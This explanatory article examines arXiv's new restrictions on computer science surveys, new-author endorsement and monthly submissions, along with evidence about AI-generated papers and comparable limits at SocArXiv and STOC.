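arXiv bans authors only after they have submitted a careless paper and a moderator has proved it. In the year to October 2026, arXiv also introduced three restrictions that apply even to authors who have done nothing wrong. Computer scientists must get survey papers through peer review before posting them, new authors need a personal endorsement, and nobody may submit more than two new papers a month.

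### Peer review before surveys and position papers

Since 31 October 2025, arXiv's computer science section has considered review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has accepted them, according to *Attention Authors* (2025), a post on arXiv's blog. Review articles are also called surveys, and position papers argue for a point of view. Authors have to include proof of peer review, and arXiv will probably reject a paper without it. Banned authors can face the same condition after their one-year ban ends, but this rule applies to all review articles and position papers in the section, regardless of the author's record.

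arXiv described this as stricter enforcement of old rules, 404 Media reported. In practice it was a big change for authors. A survey that could have gone public the same evening now has to wait months for a referee's approval.

arXiv's computer science section was receiving hundreds of review articles a month. According to The Decoder, arXiv complained that many were little more than an "annotated bibliography", a list of papers with a short summary of each. Reviews used to be rare and good because writing one took an expert months of reading, but a language model can produce a similar-looking article in minutes.

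The Stanford Digital Repository advertises itself to Stanford computer scientists as a place to post the surveys that arXiv no longer takes and get an immediate permanent identifier. Authors at poorer universities may have nothing comparable, and people who follow new work through arXiv won't see surveys posted elsewhere.

### A test of the survey rule

arXiv gave no figures to show that reviews were the problem. Yanai Elazar and Antoniak tried to supply some, using papers posted between 2020 and 2025. They had Gemma 2, a language model from Google, sort about 124,000 papers in four subjects into reviews and others by title and abstract, counting position papers as reviews. On 140 computer science papers that people had labelled by hand, about 93% of those it called reviews really were, and it found 91% of the reviews.

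They then estimated how much of each group was AI-generated, once with Pangram and once with the Alpha estimator, which works out the AI share of a whole collection from how often certain adjectives occur. On computer science papers from before ChatGPT, Pangram made no false accusations, but Alpha put the AI share at 13.1% for reviews and 1.9% for other papers, when it should have been about zero. Elazar and Antoniak corrected for this:

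corrected share = (estimated share − false share) / (1 − false share)

If Alpha's raw estimate were 30% for both groups, the corrected share would be 19.4% for reviews and 28.6% for other papers. Without the correction, the method could have produced much of the difference between the groups.

After it, reviews still had more AI writing. The table gives the estimates for computer science in 2025.

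| | Reviews and position papers | Other papers |
|---|---|---|
| Papers posted | 12,133 | 141,775 |
| AI-generated, by Alpha | 3,420 (28.2%) | 26,736 (18.9%) |
| AI-generated, by Pangram | 4,783 (39.4%) | 26,801 (18.9%) |

The Pangram percentages here follow from the counts, but elsewhere the study gives them as 43.3% and 23.3%. The main result holds with either set of percentages because there are so many more non-review papers than reviews. AI-generated papers that aren't reviews outnumber AI-generated reviews almost six to one by Pangram's count and nearly eight to one by Alpha's.

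Both methods analyze only the abstract, so the label "AI-generated" is too broad. When Elazar and Antoniak ran Pangram on the full text of 430 papers with flagged abstracts, it flagged 57.9% of them. Many authors evidently let a model write the abstract but wrote most of the paper themselves.

Elazar and Antoniak go a little too far in concluding that the rule makes little sense as a way to save moderators' time. They could study only the papers arXiv had posted, because their requests for data on rejected ones were unsuccessful. If moderators were already rejecting many bad surveys, the posted papers would understate the work that surveys caused. The rule is also quick to apply, since a moderator can decline a survey for lack of proof without reading it.

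But they are right about the scale. The 12,133 reviews come to about 1,000 a month, when arXiv was receiving around 26,000 papers. Removing all the reviews would have cut submissions by less than 4%, and monthly submissions grew by about 14,000 over the following year.

The burden also varies widely by field. In a second sample, covering ten computer science categories, reviews and position papers made up 49.2% of Computers and Society, which includes subjects such as education, ethics and law, but 2.4% of Computer Vision. Elazar and Antoniak warn that Computers and Society could lose half its papers. That is an upper limit, because authors can still post a survey once a journal has accepted it, although this would delay it by months.

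In arXiv's defence, Computers and Society also had the highest share of AI-generated papers of the ten, at 20.2%. But its authors often argue for a position, survey the literature and report new data in a single paper, so someone has to decide whether it counts as a review. According to Elazar and Antoniak's contact inside arXiv, the first sorting uses only the title and abstract, and a moderator makes the final decision on the papers it flags. An author with new data could improve their chances by mentioning it in the first sentence of the abstract.

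### Personal endorsement for new authors

Since 21 January 2026, new authors have needed a personal endorsement even if they have a university email address. People who had already posted in the same section of arXiv are exempt. Library Learning Space reported that Ralph Wijers, then chair of arXiv's editorial council, called the change an attempt to clamp down on fraudulent submissions.

The change closed the route that a language model recommended to Ginsparg's son. It also sensibly targets newcomers, who are more likely to cite papers that don't exist. But endorsers don't referee the paper, so a newcomer needs only one willing acquaintance with a few arXiv papers, and a paper mill could ask a former client to endorse.

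Independent researchers have always found endorsement hard to get, and the January change made little difference to them because most had no university address. It hurt researchers who have a university address but no colleagues on arXiv. While a doctoral student at Princeton can ask someone down the corridor, a lecturer at a small college who has written a first statistics paper may have to email strangers, who have good reason to ignore the request.

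*Open Letter* (2026) comes from an independent researcher who complained to arXiv about the endorsement system that January. The researcher proposed that arXiv hold unendorsed papers in a provisional state while its own reviewers looked at them. By the researcher's account, arXiv did not address the substance of the complaint. When the researcher disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, arXiv replied that "we cannot make exceptions". The proposal would help people without contacts, but it would also give arXiv the papers that endorsement is meant to keep out of the queue. A small number of provisional places each month might be a workable compromise.

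Endorsement did not stop the growth in submissions. It may have slowed that growth, but arXiv doesn't seem to have published how many newcomers failed to find an endorser.

### Two new papers a month

Since 1 October 2026, each author can make at most two new submissions per calendar month, across all subjects, and have at most three active at any time. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the maths social network Mathstodon, pointed out that the active-submission limit dates from 2024, so only the monthly limit was new. Before October, individual moderators decided which authors to slow down, according to Gault. arXiv can still set a lower limit for a particular author.

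If "active" means submitted and not yet public, the two limits can interact. An author who submits two papers in October and has both put on hold gets two new slots in November, but can use only one until a held paper clears. The limit of three therefore mostly affects people whose papers moderators have doubts about.

Avasthi, citing arXiv's FAQ, reports that rejected papers count towards the monthly limit, but papers that the author withdraws before they go public do not. telescoper (2026) wondered whether new versions of old papers would count too. arXiv limits new versions separately, to one a week after the fifth version.

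Of the kinds of weak papers Boboris complained about when announcing the cap, it should be most effective against "salami" papers, which split one study into several papers. An author who has split a study into six papers now needs three months to post them all, but could post the whole study as one paper today. The cap should be least effective against dense AI-written papers, because someone who posts one a month is well within the limit.

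Each paper counts only toward the submitter's cap, so co-authors can take turns. telescoper expects large collaborations to get around the cap this way, and arXiv advises co-authors to coordinate. Four co-authors can submit eight papers a month between them. Avasthi objects that a paper mill can rotate its submitters just as easily. The endorsement rule makes that somewhat harder because a mill must find endorsers for new accounts, but it can still use clients who have posted before.

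The cap is therefore hardest on people who write alone. Avasthi's examples of innocent victims are a laboratory with three papers ready after two years of work, a student posting thesis chapters, and anyone with a conference deadline. The laboratory can divide its submissions among its members, but a student who is the sole author of four chapters has to spread them over two months, or longer if a moderator rejects one.

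Avasthi also argues that if a small share of authors cause the strain, as Dietterich has said, arXiv should restrict only those authors. The cap already does this to some extent, because it doesn't affect anyone who submits two or fewer papers a month. It also applies equally to everyone, so moderators don't have to decide which authors are causing the strain. Avasthi's point about rejections is stronger. An author whose paper is wrongly rejected now also loses half of that month's allowance, so authors may hold back unusual work that deserved a chance.

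### The first month under the cap

arXiv received 42,152 submissions in October 2026, the first month of the cap, which Times Higher Education reported as a record. That is 4.4% more than in September. October is a day longer, so the daily average rose by only about 1%, but the extra day was a Saturday and both months had 22 weekdays.

There is no visible sign that the cap reduced total submissions in October. The actual figure lies between two estimates of what arXiv would have received without the cap. Submissions had grown by about 40% a year since 2024, or 2.8% a month, and at that rate arXiv would have received about 41,500 in October. At the rate between March and September, which was closer to 5% a month, it would have received about 42,400.

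Detecting a modest effect would take several months of data, preferably from the same months in two years. Submissions vary with the academic calendar, which could easily hide a reduction of a few per cent. Some authors may also have had a co-author submit for them, which would leave the total unchanged.

If arXiv enforced the limit of two throughout October, at least 21,076 different people must have submitted papers that month. The record therefore can't have come from a handful of people uploading dozens of papers each, at least not under their own names.

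The total number of submissions is also a poor measure of success. Boboris also presented the cap as a way to share moderators' time fairly, which it could do even if submissions grow. If 95 of every 100 submitters send one good paper a month and the other five send six bad ones each, moderators get 125 papers, 30 of them bad. A limit of two per person would cut that to 105, ten of them bad. If 20 new people then sent one good paper each, the total would return to 125, but the moderators' work would be much easier because only ten would be bad. arXiv could settle whether the cap works by publishing the number of submissions per person, the rejection rate and the length of the queue, before and after 1 October.

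### Limits at SocArXiv and STOC

SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, limits how many papers an author can submit each week. This is less restrictive for prolific authors, since even a limit of one paper a week would allow 52 a year, compared with 24 at arXiv. A student with four finished chapters could post them within a month. But a weekly limit does little to stop someone who produces a machine-written paper every few days and is willing to wait to post them.

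SocArXiv also paused submissions on AI topics so that its moderators could reject them faster while a volunteer committee worked out a policy on AI-assisted writing. The pause is cruder than arXiv's survey rule because it shuts out sound empirical studies of AI too. SocArXiv invited researchers with such studies to appeal by email, and apologised for the requirement.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, allows each author five submissions for its 2027 meeting. Its programme committee explained the rules in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026). The limit applies to every author of a paper, so coauthors can't avoid it by taking turns uploading. The drawback is that a professor who has written a paper with each of six students may have to choose one to leave out.

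Despite the limit, the conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, compared with about 800 for previous editions. As at arXiv, a limit per person can't control the total when more people are submitting.

STOC has two other rules that may matter more. The list of submissions is public and names the authors, so a bad paper does some harm to their reputations even if the committee rejects it. Each paper also needs a video in which an author explains the work. The committee is concerned that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them, and a video tests that understanding fairly directly. arXiv would find the video rule hard to copy, because at ten minutes a video, October's submissions would take about 7,000 hours to watch.

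### A fluent, accurate and worthless paper

Suppose an author asks an AI agent to compare two standard forecasting methods on bus arrivals in one town. The agent runs the code correctly, cites 40 real papers that support its claims, and reports that one method is 0.2% more accurate. The paper reads smoothly and everything in it is true, but it's of no use to other researchers. The table shows how arXiv's four measures would deal with this paper.

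| Measure | What it acts on | Would it stop the bus paper? |
|---|---|---|
| One-year ban | Proof that authors didn't check AI output | No |
| Survey rule | Reviews and position papers in computer science | No, because it reports new results |
| Endorsement | Authors new to a section | Only if the author is new and nobody will endorse them |
| Monthly cap | New papers per submitter | Only if the author has already submitted two that month |

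The ban fails because it requires a visible error. A moderator who looked up the paper's 40 references would find every one. The paper contains no leftover chatbot remarks, and the numbers in its table come from a real experiment. The author may never have opened the file, but nothing in the paper proves it, and arXiv requires incontrovertible evidence. The Next Web also expects the ban to miss papers that are "fluent but scientifically vacuous".

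Better AI will widen this gap. An author who never checks anything risks a ban today because models still make up references. If models stopped doing that, the same author could post unread papers for years and moderators couldn't prove a violation.

A survey of bus forecasting methods would face stricter rules on arXiv, at least in computer science, where it would have to pass peer review before being submitted. An undemanding journal might accept it, however. In statistics, the survey could go straight to an arXiv moderator.

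The cap applies equally to good and worthless papers, but it is the only measure that limits how many bus papers an established author can post. An author working alone who had an agent repeat the study for 200 towns would need more than eight years to submit a separate paper for each town. Combining the results into one paper would be quicker, and that paper might be worth reading.

To stop the first bus paper, a moderator would have to read it and decline it for lack of significance, which arXiv's ordinary rules allow. The other measures help indirectly by giving moderators more time to read submissions. Software could not easily replace that reading. Avasthi suggests that arXiv handle papers faster if their data, code and earlier versions can be inspected, and have machines check whether the methods support the claims. The first bus paper would easily pass these checks, since the agent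 kept all its files and made no mistakes.

Avasthi might not see that as a failure. On this view, preprint servers exist partly for small, unfinished and negative results, because someone in another laboratory or field can start building on them months or years earlier than if they had to wait for a finished paper. The town's bus company, for example, might want to know which method to use.
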